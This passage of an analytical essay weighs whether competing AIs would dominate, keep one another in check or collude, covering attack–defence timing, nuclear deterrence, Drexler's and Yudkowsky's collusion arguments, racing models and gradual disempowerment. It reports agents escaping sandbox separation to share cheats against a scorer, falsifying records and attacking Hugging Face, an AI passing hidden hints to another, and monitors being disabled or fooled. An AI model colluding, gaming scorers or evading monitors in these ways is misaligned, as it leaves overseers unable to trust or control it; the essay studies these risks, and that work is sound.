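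Uncertainty about who is ahead, by contrast, makes attacking less attractive. Suppose an AI knows that the lag is six months but thinks it equally likely that it is the leader or the follower. An attack takes four months to prepare and a defence three. If the AI is the leader, its attack will succeed, because its rival starts six months later and won't have a defence until month nine. If it is the follower, its attack will come far too late, and without a defence it may be destroyed in the meantime. Its attack now has a one-half chance of success, where a known leader's would be certain to succeed, so defending itself becomes much more attractive.

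For this reason the draft suggests keeping AIs poorly informed about their rivals' abilities. The advice depends on the model's assumption that AIs cannot bargain. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that the political scientist James Fearon identified private information as one of the main reasons states fight wars that a bargain could have avoided. If AIs can bargain, keeping them poorly informed might therefore cause an attack instead of preventing one.

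Adding more agents also makes domination harder, because the leader must satisfy AT < LT + DT against each of them and divide its resources among the attacks. If the leader had a 92 percent chance against each of five rivals and the outcomes were independent, its chance of beating them all would be about 66 percent. But if all five ran near-copies of the same model, the leader could exploit a single flaw to defeat them all, and its chance would stay close to 92 percent. A variety of AIs with different weaknesses therefore offers more protection than a large number of similar ones.

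### Does attack or defence gain more from AI?

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein take their idea of an attack from computer security, where they think attackers have the advantage when neither side has invested much. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The defence works only if both found the same flaw, a one percent chance. If each finds 50, the attacker almost certainly has at least one that the defender missed. But if each finds all 100, the defender can fix everything. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern the draft takes from Garfinkel and Dafoe's 2019 work.

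Better AI could therefore help either side, depending on how nearly complete the defender's search is. A defender can improve its position by searching first. Developers can look for flaws before they release a program, and the partners who had early access to Claude Mythos Preview could fix some flaws before the public had the model. The draft recommends this kind of head start because it shortens DT. But once a flaw is found, someone still has to write a fix and install it on every vulnerable machine, and a power station can't always shut down its control system for an update.

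The example with 100 flaws probably exaggerates the attacker's advantage. Some flaws are much easier to find than others, so the two sides will often find the same ones. The argument also assumes that attacks are faster because they take less effort, which doesn't follow. The offence–defence balance usually measures how much effort each side needs, while the model depends on how long each side takes. A defence might take ten times as much effort as an attack and still be ready sooner if the defender has enough computers working in parallel. The draft cites Slayton's 2017 study as a more sceptical view of the attacker's advantage. Its own claim that defence probably takes longer than attack is explicitly provisional.

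### How quickly could an AI lead become military power?

An AI that had disabled every rival AI could still face opposition from governments, which might be able to destroy the data centres it runs on. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not apply their model to a conflict with humanity, because they expect it to look more like a conventional war and because people have no takeoff time or lag time. The question then is how large a technological lead an agent needs to defeat armies.

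Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that at several points in history, a 30-year lead would have been enough to conquer the world. To compare countries from different periods, he borrowed the Elo ratings used to rank chess players, in which a 400-point advantage gives the stronger player about a 90 percent chance of winning. He thought the Germany of 1939, transported back to 1910, would have been about 400 points ahead of the entire world.

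His strongest cases come from naval and air warfare. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within about a decade, and later ships made those steamships obsolete too. He thought fighter planes could shoot down opponents from 30 years earlier until they ran out of ammunition. He also pointed to the few advanced countries that had divided up most of the world. In his view, no country conquered everyone because none could keep its technology to itself for 30 years. Britain tried to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs. A single project might be able to protect its secrets more easily. Even with spies in the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union needed four more years to build a bomb.

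In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he admitted a mistake in his argument that a project could keep an equivalent lead once progress sped up. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a leader has 30 ideas that its rivals lack, and each rival gains ten ideas a year. The leader is three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times as fast and the lead grows to only 40 ideas, the leader is then about five months ahead.

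Kokotajlo compared this to two cars accelerating onto a motorway. If each relies only on its own engine, the first stays three seconds ahead while the distance between them grows. If a strong wind pushes both cars equally, the distance grows a little but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. The wind stands for discoveries everyone can use. A project that makes most of its own progress in secret can keep its lead in time, but if it depends mainly on public research, that lead will shrink as the whole field speeds up.

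He concluded that his "original argument was wrong" and that shared progress works strongly against domination. He still thought that a lead of four months to three years would probably be enough if somebody could maintain it. One commenter asked whether military advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than the lead in time, and he agreed that it might. In the lag–attack–defence model, the lag matters only relative to AT − DT. If progress makes all three durations ten times shorter, the result is unchanged. The leader gains only if attack and defence times shrink by a larger factor than the lag does.

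Another weakness of the historical cases is that they compare whole countries, which had shipyards, armies and millions of workers as well as better designs. A company with plans for a warship 30 years ahead of its time would still have to build it. According to Kokotajlo's review, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a major power might pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company, or the AIs that had taken it over, might gain control of a government through lobbying and activism. It would then command an existing army, so the time needed for the attack would depend on politics rather than manufacturing.

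Better technology does not always win wars either. The United States had far better military technology of every kind than the Taliban, but it withdrew from Afghanistan in 2021 and the Taliban returned to power. Most wars are limited, and the stronger side often decides that victory is not worth the lives and money it would take. The war in Afghanistan is good evidence that a leader might be unable to govern a country that resists it, but weaker evidence that others could stop the leader, since the Taliban could never overrule the United States elsewhere. An AI that cared only about preventing interference might not need to occupy any territory.

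### Could AI defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that Kokotajlo's pattern still holds. A wooden fleet could do little harm to an ironclad, but a 30-year-old nuclear missile can still destroy a modern city. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) therefore separates two levels of military advantage. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries with cyberweapons or advanced drones while their nuclear deterrents still worked. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance as well. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) similarly defines a decisive strategic advantage as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by opponents. A leader with only subnuclear dominance would not meet this definition, because it could not counter a nuclear strike.

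Goldstein and Salib (2025) explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that during the Cold War, each superpower could expect that if it attacked, the other would destroy it in a second strike. To escape this threat, an AI leader must destroy the other side's weapons, prevent their launch or intercept them in flight. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told Rodriguez that destroying an entire arsenal in a "splendid first strike" would require finding every weapon, including those on submarines and mobile launchers.

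That condition is very hard to meet. Suppose a country has ten submarines at sea, each able to destroy several cities, and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and sinking each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker sinks all ten only 60 percent of the time. To have a 99 percent chance of sinking them all, it needs a 99.9 percent chance against each.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for how valuable the prize must be before a first strike is worth the risk:

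V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D is the damage from retaliation and I is the cost of attacking. If I is 1 and D is 1,000, a strike with a 50 percent chance is worthwhile only for a prize of about 1,000. The threshold falls to 112 at 90 percent and to 11 at 99 percent, so the last few percentage points matter a great deal. The same paper treats a race to AGI as a case with no second strike, because it assumes that the winner will dominate in every domain. This takes for granted the dominance that an AI leader would have to achieve.

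Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* says a state would have a decisive advantage if it could disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, describes how AI might help a leader do this. AI could analyse intelligence to locate warheads, missiles and submarines, and autonomous weapons could strike them and their command centres very quickly. Pimpale's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a large lead could make a disarming strike possible.

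Lalwani and her co-author Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that AI probably will not end deterrence. They seem to be right about a lead of a few months. A leader could use better analysis to learn more from existing sensors, but it would probably also need new sensors, drones or interceptors, which take time to build and deploy. A state that saw them coming could hide its launchers better or build more missiles. Interception also has to be nearly perfect, because a shield that stops 95 out of 100 warheads still lets five through.

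An attack on nuclear command and control could be much faster, because it might need only software. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* points out that AI is becoming more closely integrated with the systems that control nuclear weapons, which could give an attacker new ways to break in. But the leader could not test the attack on the real system without risking discovery, so it would have to expose its cities to possible retaliation while relying on software that had worked only in simulations.

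The leader's prospects would improve over several years of very fast progress. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), states generally take a very long time to change their strategic defences, so an adversary with much faster research might find new weaknesses before those states could fix the old ones. It adds that constant innovation could probably preserve the ability to retaliate, but at the risk of an arms race. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* is more pessimistic. It argues that nuclear weapons would only delay defeat for states without comparable AI, because they could not use the extra time well enough to prevent it.

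A state that feared losing its deterrent could respond more quickly by automating retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes the argument for systems like the Soviet Dead Hand, which could help ensure retaliation even if a first strike crippled a country's command network. Automation would be cheap compared with rebuilding a submarine fleet, but it would make a false alarm more dangerous. In 1983 the Soviet Union put its nuclear forces on higher alert in response to a NATO exercise, and a machine with authority to launch might have done so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

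Rivals might risk automating their nuclear systems even if the leader had no working counter to their weapons. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* considers how beliefs about technological progress affect the risks countries take with AI in nuclear systems. A leader that exaggerates its abilities could frighten its rivals into automation. It could also start a war it expected to win because it underestimated their abilities.

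Deterrence also depends on the opponent having something to lose. A government has cities and a population to protect, but an AI acting for itself might care only about the computers it runs on. If some of these were in the threatened country, that country would have to bomb its own territory to destroy them. A government is also unlikely to start a nuclear war over every loss. It might launch its missiles to stop an invasion, but probably not because foreign AIs had gradually taken over its economy or persuaded its voters.

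## Would several powerful AIs keep one another in check?

If no AI overpowers the rest, people will live among several very powerful ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think this would probably be safer than living under a single AI. In their thought experiment, each new AI has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AI defeats all the others, there is a 10 percent chance that it shares those values. If a large population of AIs survives, about a tenth of them will share those values, so people will have some powerful advocates.

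Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two reasons why a minority of advocates might be enough. People may survive if a critical mass of the AIs is aligned, which could be far less than half. People might also have some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do in international politics. Their preference for many AIs is tentative, because a long war among AIs could kill people nobody was targeting. If such wars are likely enough, it might be safer to gamble once on a single AI.

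### How many aligned AIs would be enough?

The thought experiment leaves open how many aligned AIs make a critical mass, and the comparison depends on that number. The table shows the chance of getting at least that many aligned AIs out of ten. A single AI has a 10 percent chance of being aligned.

| Aligned AIs needed | Ten independent AIs | Ten AIs that are all aligned or all misaligned |
|---|---|---|
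| At least one | 65% | 10% |
| At least two | 26% | 10% |
| At least three | 7% | 10% |
| At least five | 0.16% | 10% |

The first figure is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, and the others also come from the binomial distribution. Ten independent AIs are safer than one if people need only one or two aligned AIs, but more dangerous if they need three. With 100 independent AIs, people would have a 98 percent chance of getting at least five aligned AIs, but only a 0.2 percent chance of getting at least 20. A large population therefore makes the outcome nearly certain, and that outcome is good only if the critical mass is below 10 percent.

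If all ten AIs share one flaw, perhaps because their developers copied the same training method, ten are no better than one. But correlation helps when people need at least half of the AIs to be aligned. Suppose there is an even chance that the AIs are perfectly correlated, so that either all ten are aligned or none are, and otherwise they are independent. Compared with full independence, the chance of at least one aligned AI falls from 65 to 38 percent, while the chance of at least five rises from 0.16 to about 5 percent.

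The number of aligned AIs needed depends on what they have to do. One honest AI might be enough to expose a plot, provided people believe it and can still act. Defending people in a war might require aligned AIs to control most of the world's computing power. If any misaligned AI could kill everyone, all ten would have to be aligned, and the chance of that is one in ten billion if they are independent.

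The misaligned AIs also won't necessarily be on the same side. If nine misaligned AIs distrust one another, a tenth that is aligned may hold the balance of power, but if the nine can work together, they outnumber it.

### Why collusion might be hard

The engineer Eric Drexler has made the most detailed case that people can prevent AIs from colluding. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he starts by describing advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which performs a task, and he rejects the assumption that it must be a mind with goals of its own. One of these services is the development of new services. His standard example is a translation system, which might draw on enormous knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives but only turns one piece of text into another.

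In this model, AI can still improve very quickly because AI tools automate more and more of AI research, without any single agent having to rewrite itself. Developers can build agents, but progress does not depend on them. Drexler warns that the same services could empower bad actors or help somebody build a dangerous agent, and he does not claim that such a world would be safe by default.

People could then use some AIs to check the work of others. The usual objection is that the AIs would secretly cooperate to deceive their users. Drexler replies that collusion depends on circumstances, most of which the people who build a system can choose. His 2019 report lists five, and his 2025 restatement, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, adds communication.

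| Collusion is easier with | Collusion is harder with | What a builder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Few AIs | Many AIs | Have several systems propose competing answers |
| A plot that works even if some refuse | A plot that fails unless all join | Employ several critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Reward critics for finding faults in proposals |
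| Free communication | Few, limited channels | Connect systems only where the work requires it |
| Repeated decisions that others can see | Single decisions that others mostly can't see | Use fixed models with no memory of earlier problems |
| Shared knowledge of all these facts | Little shared knowledge | Give each system only the information its task needs |

Repetition matters because it lets conspirators punish betrayal. Companies in a cartel can watch one another's prices and retaliate against anyone who undercuts the rest. An AI that makes one decision and never learns what the others decided cannot retaliate.

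Suppose any one of ten critics can stop a harmful plan by speaking up, and each has a 20 percent chance of doing so. If the critics are independent, the plan gets through about 11 percent of the time. With 20 independent critics, it gets through about 1 percent of the time. But if the ten critics are copies with the same information, and so all react the same way, it gets through 80 percent of the time.

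More critics also mean more false alarms. If each one objects to 5 percent of sound plans, ten independent critics will raise at least one objection to about 40 percent of them. Somebody then has to decide which objections are right, and a person who can't understand the plan may not understand the criticism either. In his 2025 essay, Drexler leaves that decision to people, with competing AIs to advise them. Other AIs would draw up the plans, specialised agents would carry them out step by step, and a separate group would monitor budgets and results. Drexler compares this arrangement to a human organisation, which can do things that none of its members could do alone.

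Drexler's argument requires somebody to control what each AI knows and which other AIs it can contact. That is plausible for question-answering systems inside one organisation, but it poorly describes a world in which five companies' AIs act on the open internet. Those AIs would be few, could talk freely and would deal with one another repeatedly, so Drexler's own list suggests they could collude fairly easily. His argument therefore offers little support for Altman's hope that many AIs will contain the bad ones without anyone arranging it.

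### A constitution for AIs

Duettmann, Miller and Peterson, in *Gaming the Future*, try to extend mutual restraint to all of society. The book's chapter *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, from Foresight Institute, describes civilisation as a superintelligence that already serves human interests fairly well, because it combines the knowledge of many specialists through voluntary exchange. They would bring AIs into this system rather than build one AI to replace it. An AI that is one small player among many gains from rules that let it trade with the others, so it has a reason to uphold those rules.

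The chapter takes the US Constitution as its model. The framers gave each official as little power as the job required and made institutions check one another, rather than trying to find rulers with perfect values. They accepted slower government to avoid tyranny. For AI, the chapter recommends the same modest aim of avoiding the worst outcomes until later generations can improve on the design. It also argues that even trying to build a single dominant AI is dangerous, because others might start a war to prevent it, whether or not the attempt would have succeeded. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* summarises the proposal and adds that it depends on strong computer security.

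Competition might restrain an AI even without a constitution. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies the economics of competing jurisdictions, where a ruler who takes too much from his subjects may lose them to a neighbour. In Thompson's simple model, "surprisingly weak conditions" are enough to keep a superintelligence that wants to acquire wealth from taking everything. Competition restrains AIs in this way only if people can leave and the AIs have some reason to want them. An AI that does not take everything might still take most of what people have.

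Human checks and balances work partly because officials find it hard to conspire in secret, but the chapter gives an example of AIs doing so easily. In an experiment by De Witt and colleagues, an AI that gave investment advice received bad inside news about Microsoft. It was not supposed to disclose the news, but it was allowed to discuss the weather. When asked about investing in Microsoft, it mentioned clouds on the horizon. A second AI understood the hint and changed its investment advice accordingly. The experiment's setup strongly encouraged this trick, so the result is evidence that AIs can conspire this way, but not that they would choose to.

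Even a stable balance of power may not protect outsiders. In 1884 and 1885, rival European powers met in Berlin and agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa. The agreement reduced the risk of war between them, but no African government took part in making it.

### A deal that leaves people out

Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AIs to make much the same deal. In point 34 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He thinks the obvious equilibrium is for the 20 to cooperate with one another and not with people. Their agreement would depend on each one's ability to reason reliably about the others' code, which people can't do. He adds in point 35 that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, so playing them off against one another would stop working.

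His example has one AI designing tiny machines while another checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its design through. If the checker can verify that commitment, it approves the design. The designer doesn't have to know that the checker wants paperclips, because half the universe is useful for almost any goal.

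Under this deal, the designer could break its promise once the machines had made it powerful. In Yudkowsky's second version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside the design, and the checker can see that this new AI would divide the universe between the two of them. The two AIs have then effectively merged, because they share a successor that serves both their goals. The checker no longer has to rely on the designer's promise, but it must still be sure it has understood the code.

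Rivals with very different goals can gain a lot from such a deal. Suppose two AIs are equally strong and a war would destroy a fifth of everything they want. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80 percent, so each can expect 40 percent of the original total. If they share equally without fighting, each gets 50 percent. Only a pair with exactly opposite goals would have nothing to bargain over, such as one AI that wants to maximize the number of paperclips and another that wants to minimize it. An AI that expected to become much stronger than its rival might also prefer to wait than make a deal now.

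People would at first own the data centres and the power stations, so they could in principle join the bargain too, but Yudkowsky excludes them because they can't verify an AI's promise. *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* considers a world where no laboratory has much of a lead and people try to play several similarly capable AIs off against one another. A reader's summary of the essay compares the people to the leader of a poor country who tries to exploit the rivalry between two industrial nations. The two nations understand each other better than the leader understands either, and they see through the scheme.

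This version doesn't require anyone to read code, but history only partly supports it. Siam played Britain and France off against each other and stayed independent while they colonised its neighbours, though it lost territory to both. But Siam's government could understand the two empires about as well as they understood each other, and people might not be able to understand superintelligences as well as the superintelligences understand one another.

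### Where Drexler and Yudkowsky still disagree

Drexler has answered such arguments in online discussions. He points out that his case doesn't assume any limit on the AIs' intelligence. Defectors make large human conspiracies difficult, and he thinks builders who deliberately make their AIs different can almost guarantee that the AIs fail to align with one another. He writes that dismissing such a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem".

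In his 2019 report, Drexler also considers a worst case, in which each AI works out from very little evidence that other superintelligences exist and reasons its way to cooperating with them. He argues that an AI this clever would also work out that some of the others are unlike it and that some have the job of catching it, so it would conclude that deception was too risky.

Whether that conclusion is right depends on how much the AI stands to gain from a plot. Suppose an AI that checks others gets a reward H for reporting a plot. If it joins instead, it has a chance q of receiving a share S, and otherwise gets nothing. It joins if qS is greater than H. If H is 10 and S is 1,000, it joins whenever it thinks the chance of success is above 1 percent. Drexler's measures, such as more critics and fewer channels of communication, work by reducing q. But if the AI values half the universe a trillion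 times as much as its reward, it will join for any chance above one in a trillion.

Yudkowsky's example is therefore persuasive largely because its two AIs have unlimited goals. A checker whose only goal is to find errors in the design it is given would gain nothing from half the universe. Drexler expects most useful systems to have bounded tasks of this kind. Neither writer can settle by argument alone whether training produces AIs with bounded goals, and the builders would need to know whether most of their checkers have such goals.

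Another dispute is whether AIs could verify one another's commitments. Today's AIs are networks of billions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers whether an AI will keep a promise. AIs that could do so would have solved a problem that human researchers haven't. The bargain in *AGI Ruin* therefore seems unlikely for AIs of roughly human ability, and more plausible for AIs far beyond it. The same method might then help people check AIs, though people would have to trust whichever AI applied it.

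Even if the first powerful AIs do not collude, Yudkowsky asks what people could do with them to prevent stronger AIs from destroying the world six months later. Drexler would use them to design and test defences, then build them on a large scale before any hostile AI existed. Stronger AIs could later plan whatever they liked, "but with limited effect". This is a reasonable answer if the defenders have years, but six months is very little time to build physical defences around the world, even with excellent designs.

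The industry has also moved away from the diversity that Drexler considers natural. Since 2019 the leading companies have put most of their effort into a few general models, each of which can translate, write software and do research. When a company wants one AI to review another's work, the cheapest option is often to run a second copy of the same model. It could pay competitors to use their models as critics, but that might mean revealing its secrets.

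### What 1,200 agents did in July 2026

Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, argue that groups of AIs bring risks that single AIs do not. Until recently, there was little evidence from real use about whether AIs would organise against their developers' wishes. In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR found that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks, but it knew of no agents outside artificial scenarios taking egregious actions to gain long-term power.

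A much larger case followed within weeks. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, each in its own sandbox, a computing environment meant to be isolated from the others. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 of the agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, learned about the incident.

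An agent set up the board on 8 July after concluding that it couldn't solve its task legitimately. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted there. They soon found a way to cheat that worked for every task, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would fail them if the cheating was obvious, so they spent the following days trying to disguise it. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and the agents' most common stated reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked.

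The agents also divided the work. One agent, which had a larger budget than most, organised much of the research. Some "sacrificial" agents ended their own attempts so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted. This is hard to explain if each agent cared only about its own score. More than 7 percent of the transcripts contained records that an agent had falsified, though the investigators described those they saw as tests that were easy to notice. They found that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

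The large number of agents provided no protection because several of Drexler's other conditions were missing. Most of the activity came from one internal OpenAI model, so the agents were very similar. They had found a way to communicate despite being separated. They all wanted to pass the same kind of test, and the plan could go ahead without those who refused. The online discussion of *Brief independent investigation* quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, but the others continued.

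The incident is a poor test of whether AIs would keep one another in check, because the agents had no rival goals and no reason to report one another. It is better evidence about the precautions that builders would rely on. OpenAI had put the agents in separate sandboxes, roughly as Drexler recommends, and the separation failed. Builders who rely on limiting communication between AIs have to keep checking that the limits hold.

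The investigation was also narrow. According to the report's opening, reprinted by beSpacific (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Greenblatt says they had about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from that one week, and did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised boards in training since May. Nobody can tell from one bad week how often groups of agents have a similar opportunity and do not take it.

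### Copies and unrelated AIs

Copies of one model have unusual advantages in conspiring, because an idea that appeals to one will probably appeal to most of the others, and each can predict fairly well how the rest will respond. AIs from different developers would first have to find a common purpose. The July agents are therefore strong evidence that copies can organise themselves quickly, but much weaker evidence that unrelated AIs with opposed goals would do the same.

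A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity, so the cooperation involved more than one model, but OpenAI had trained both. Sol's share also depends on how many Sol agents were running, so it doesn't measure how readily Sol cooperated.

AIs from different companies may still have a lot in common. They learn from much of the same text, they can all write in English, and some companies train their models on the outputs of others. To measure how much this matters, researchers could mix models from several developers, reward some of them for exposing a plot, and compare the results with those from groups of copies of a single model. If the mixed groups exposed many more plots, that would support Drexler. If they colluded as readily as the copies, builders could not rely on diversity to prevent collusion. Either way, the result might not apply to superintelligences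 that can verify one another's promises.

For now, people can often read what AIs are planning. METR found that the most advanced models reasoned in ordinary language when they worked on hard tasks, which gives monitoring a good chance of working. Real monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but agents could disable or fool some of these systems. AIs might also start exchanging information in forms people can't read.

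Drexler thinks it would be unwise to depend on reading every message. He would let the AIs that develop a proposal communicate in ways that are hard to understand, but insist that the final plan be clear, since a plan has to specify concrete actions that critics can examine. This would help when a plan's harm is visible in its steps, but it would not be enough for Yudkowsky's machine designs, where the harm is in code that only the colluding checker understands.

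## Can a world of competing AIs last, and would people keep control in it?

People could lose control of a world with many AIs even if no AI tried to seize power or conspired with others. Competition rewards developers for rushing, companies for replacing their staff and governments for arming. The pressure on developers to rush begins while they are still building the AIs, before any of them is very powerful.

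### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team can therefore make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions, and this matters more when μ is small.

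Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so a team doesn't care who wins if e is 0 and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to it than losing to a rival, so its expected gain is εse/μ. But it also makes a disaster more likely whenever it wins, which costs it ε/n. The teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens when

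s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the teams choose complete safety. Adding a team doesn't change how much a small cut in safety improves any team's chance of winning. But it makes each team less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster through its own shortcuts, which gives every team less reason to be careful.

When everyone's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake only by setting its safety more than Δ below the leader's. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, just low enough that overtaking isn't worth the risk. If the lead is 0.1 and e is 1, the leader takes only a tenth of the possible precautions. Teams in a close race take much greater risks if they can see that it is close.

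The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, including the case where each team knows only its own capability.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weaker teams take risks, and adding teams makes a weak winner less likely. With μ at 6 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from about 2 percent to 0.5 percent.

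Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds that merging into a single project would end racing between Western developers, but might lead China to speed up. It would also concentrate power and leave the rest of the world with less access to advanced AI. The paper also considers whether several developers might compete to be safer. Armstrong and colleagues' model rules this out by assuming that precautions only slow a team down.

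The model describes a race with one prize, because it assumes the first AI settles everything. If several powers will survive, coming second is less of a loss, so e is lower in the model and the risk is smaller. The model therefore fits a race for dominance better than ordinary competition between companies that all expect to stay in business.

### Companies that stop serving people

Ordinary competition might be enough to cause a slower disaster. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells several stories in which humanity dies out although no single person or AI is to blame. The first begins with software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. Companies use it to automate their managers and later the rest of their staff, and any company that refuses falls behind. The automated companies trade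 faster with one another than with people, and eventually form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside.

For a while this makes people richer. Goods are cheap, and workers who lose their jobs get generous retirement packages. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and antitrust cases against them are hard to bring because the legal test is whether consumers are worse off. By the time people agree that the companies' objectives threaten human survival, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies then gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need.

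Critch then changes the details. Engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies. Governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or fall behind. The story ends the same way each time. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue whoever carries out each step. For example, if one person wanders off from a group walking to a restaurant, the others keep going, and it may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than one member not to come. Similarly, aligning or closing one company might achieve little if another takes its place, so Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure.

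One objection is that an automated company could trade just as quickly if its AI really served its shareholders, who also need oxygen. Critch's companies don't serve their shareholders because their true objectives are opaque networks of parameters tuned for productivity. His stories therefore depend on misaligned AI as well as competition.

How much competition adds to the risk of people losing control depends on how much it costs a company to look after them. Suppose companies with aligned AIs own 90 percent of all capital and grow by 9 percent a year, while the others grow by 10 percent. The others would need about 240 years to catch up. If they instead grew by 100 percent a year and the aligned companies by 90 percent, they would need about 43 years. A small handicap matters much sooner in a fast-growing economy. Even companies that serve their shareholders faithfully could pollute everyone's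 air, as many do now, so people would still need governments able to regulate them.

### Losing influence a little at a time

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if every AI did what its user asked. People influence the economy, the state and culture partly deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly by being needed. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to keep people reasonably well off. The influence that comes from being needed is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

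In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and workers receive about 60 percent of national income. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their wages. Unless somebody gave them another income, they would also lose their influence over what the economy produces. Companies would increasingly make things for whoever still had money, including other automated companies.

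Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than ever while their share of the total shrinks. If people began with 80 percent of all spending and their incomes doubled while the economy grew a hundredfold, their share would fall to 1.6 percent. In the absolute case, AIs outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford food. Owning capital may not protect people enough. They cite Millidge's comparison with the English landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

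Governments already regulate companies and could try to protect people from this, but companies also influence governments, as the tobacco industry did for decades through lobbying and advertising. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would rely on the government for everything, while it would no longer rely on them for taxes. Governments also have reasons to replace people with AI, because they compete with other governments.

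Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national income, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and developing AI delegates that argue for people's interests. But a country that limited AI might fall behind one that didn't. The paper describes such limits as mostly stopgaps and says no one has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. A single world power could at least impose the same limits everywhere, if it wanted to.

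In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička doubts that people would lose influence so quietly. He objects that gradual scenarios include the feedback that speeds up this loss but leave out the feedback that would slow it down. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. Depositors who expect a sound bank to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Fear of advanced AI could likewise cause political upheaval before the AI arrives, an upheaval he calls a social singularity.

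This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, though Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance. They expect it to fail because companies would use their growing wealth to sway governments and public opinion. Whether resistance fails probably depends on timing, since a general strike is a powerful threat only while companies need workers.

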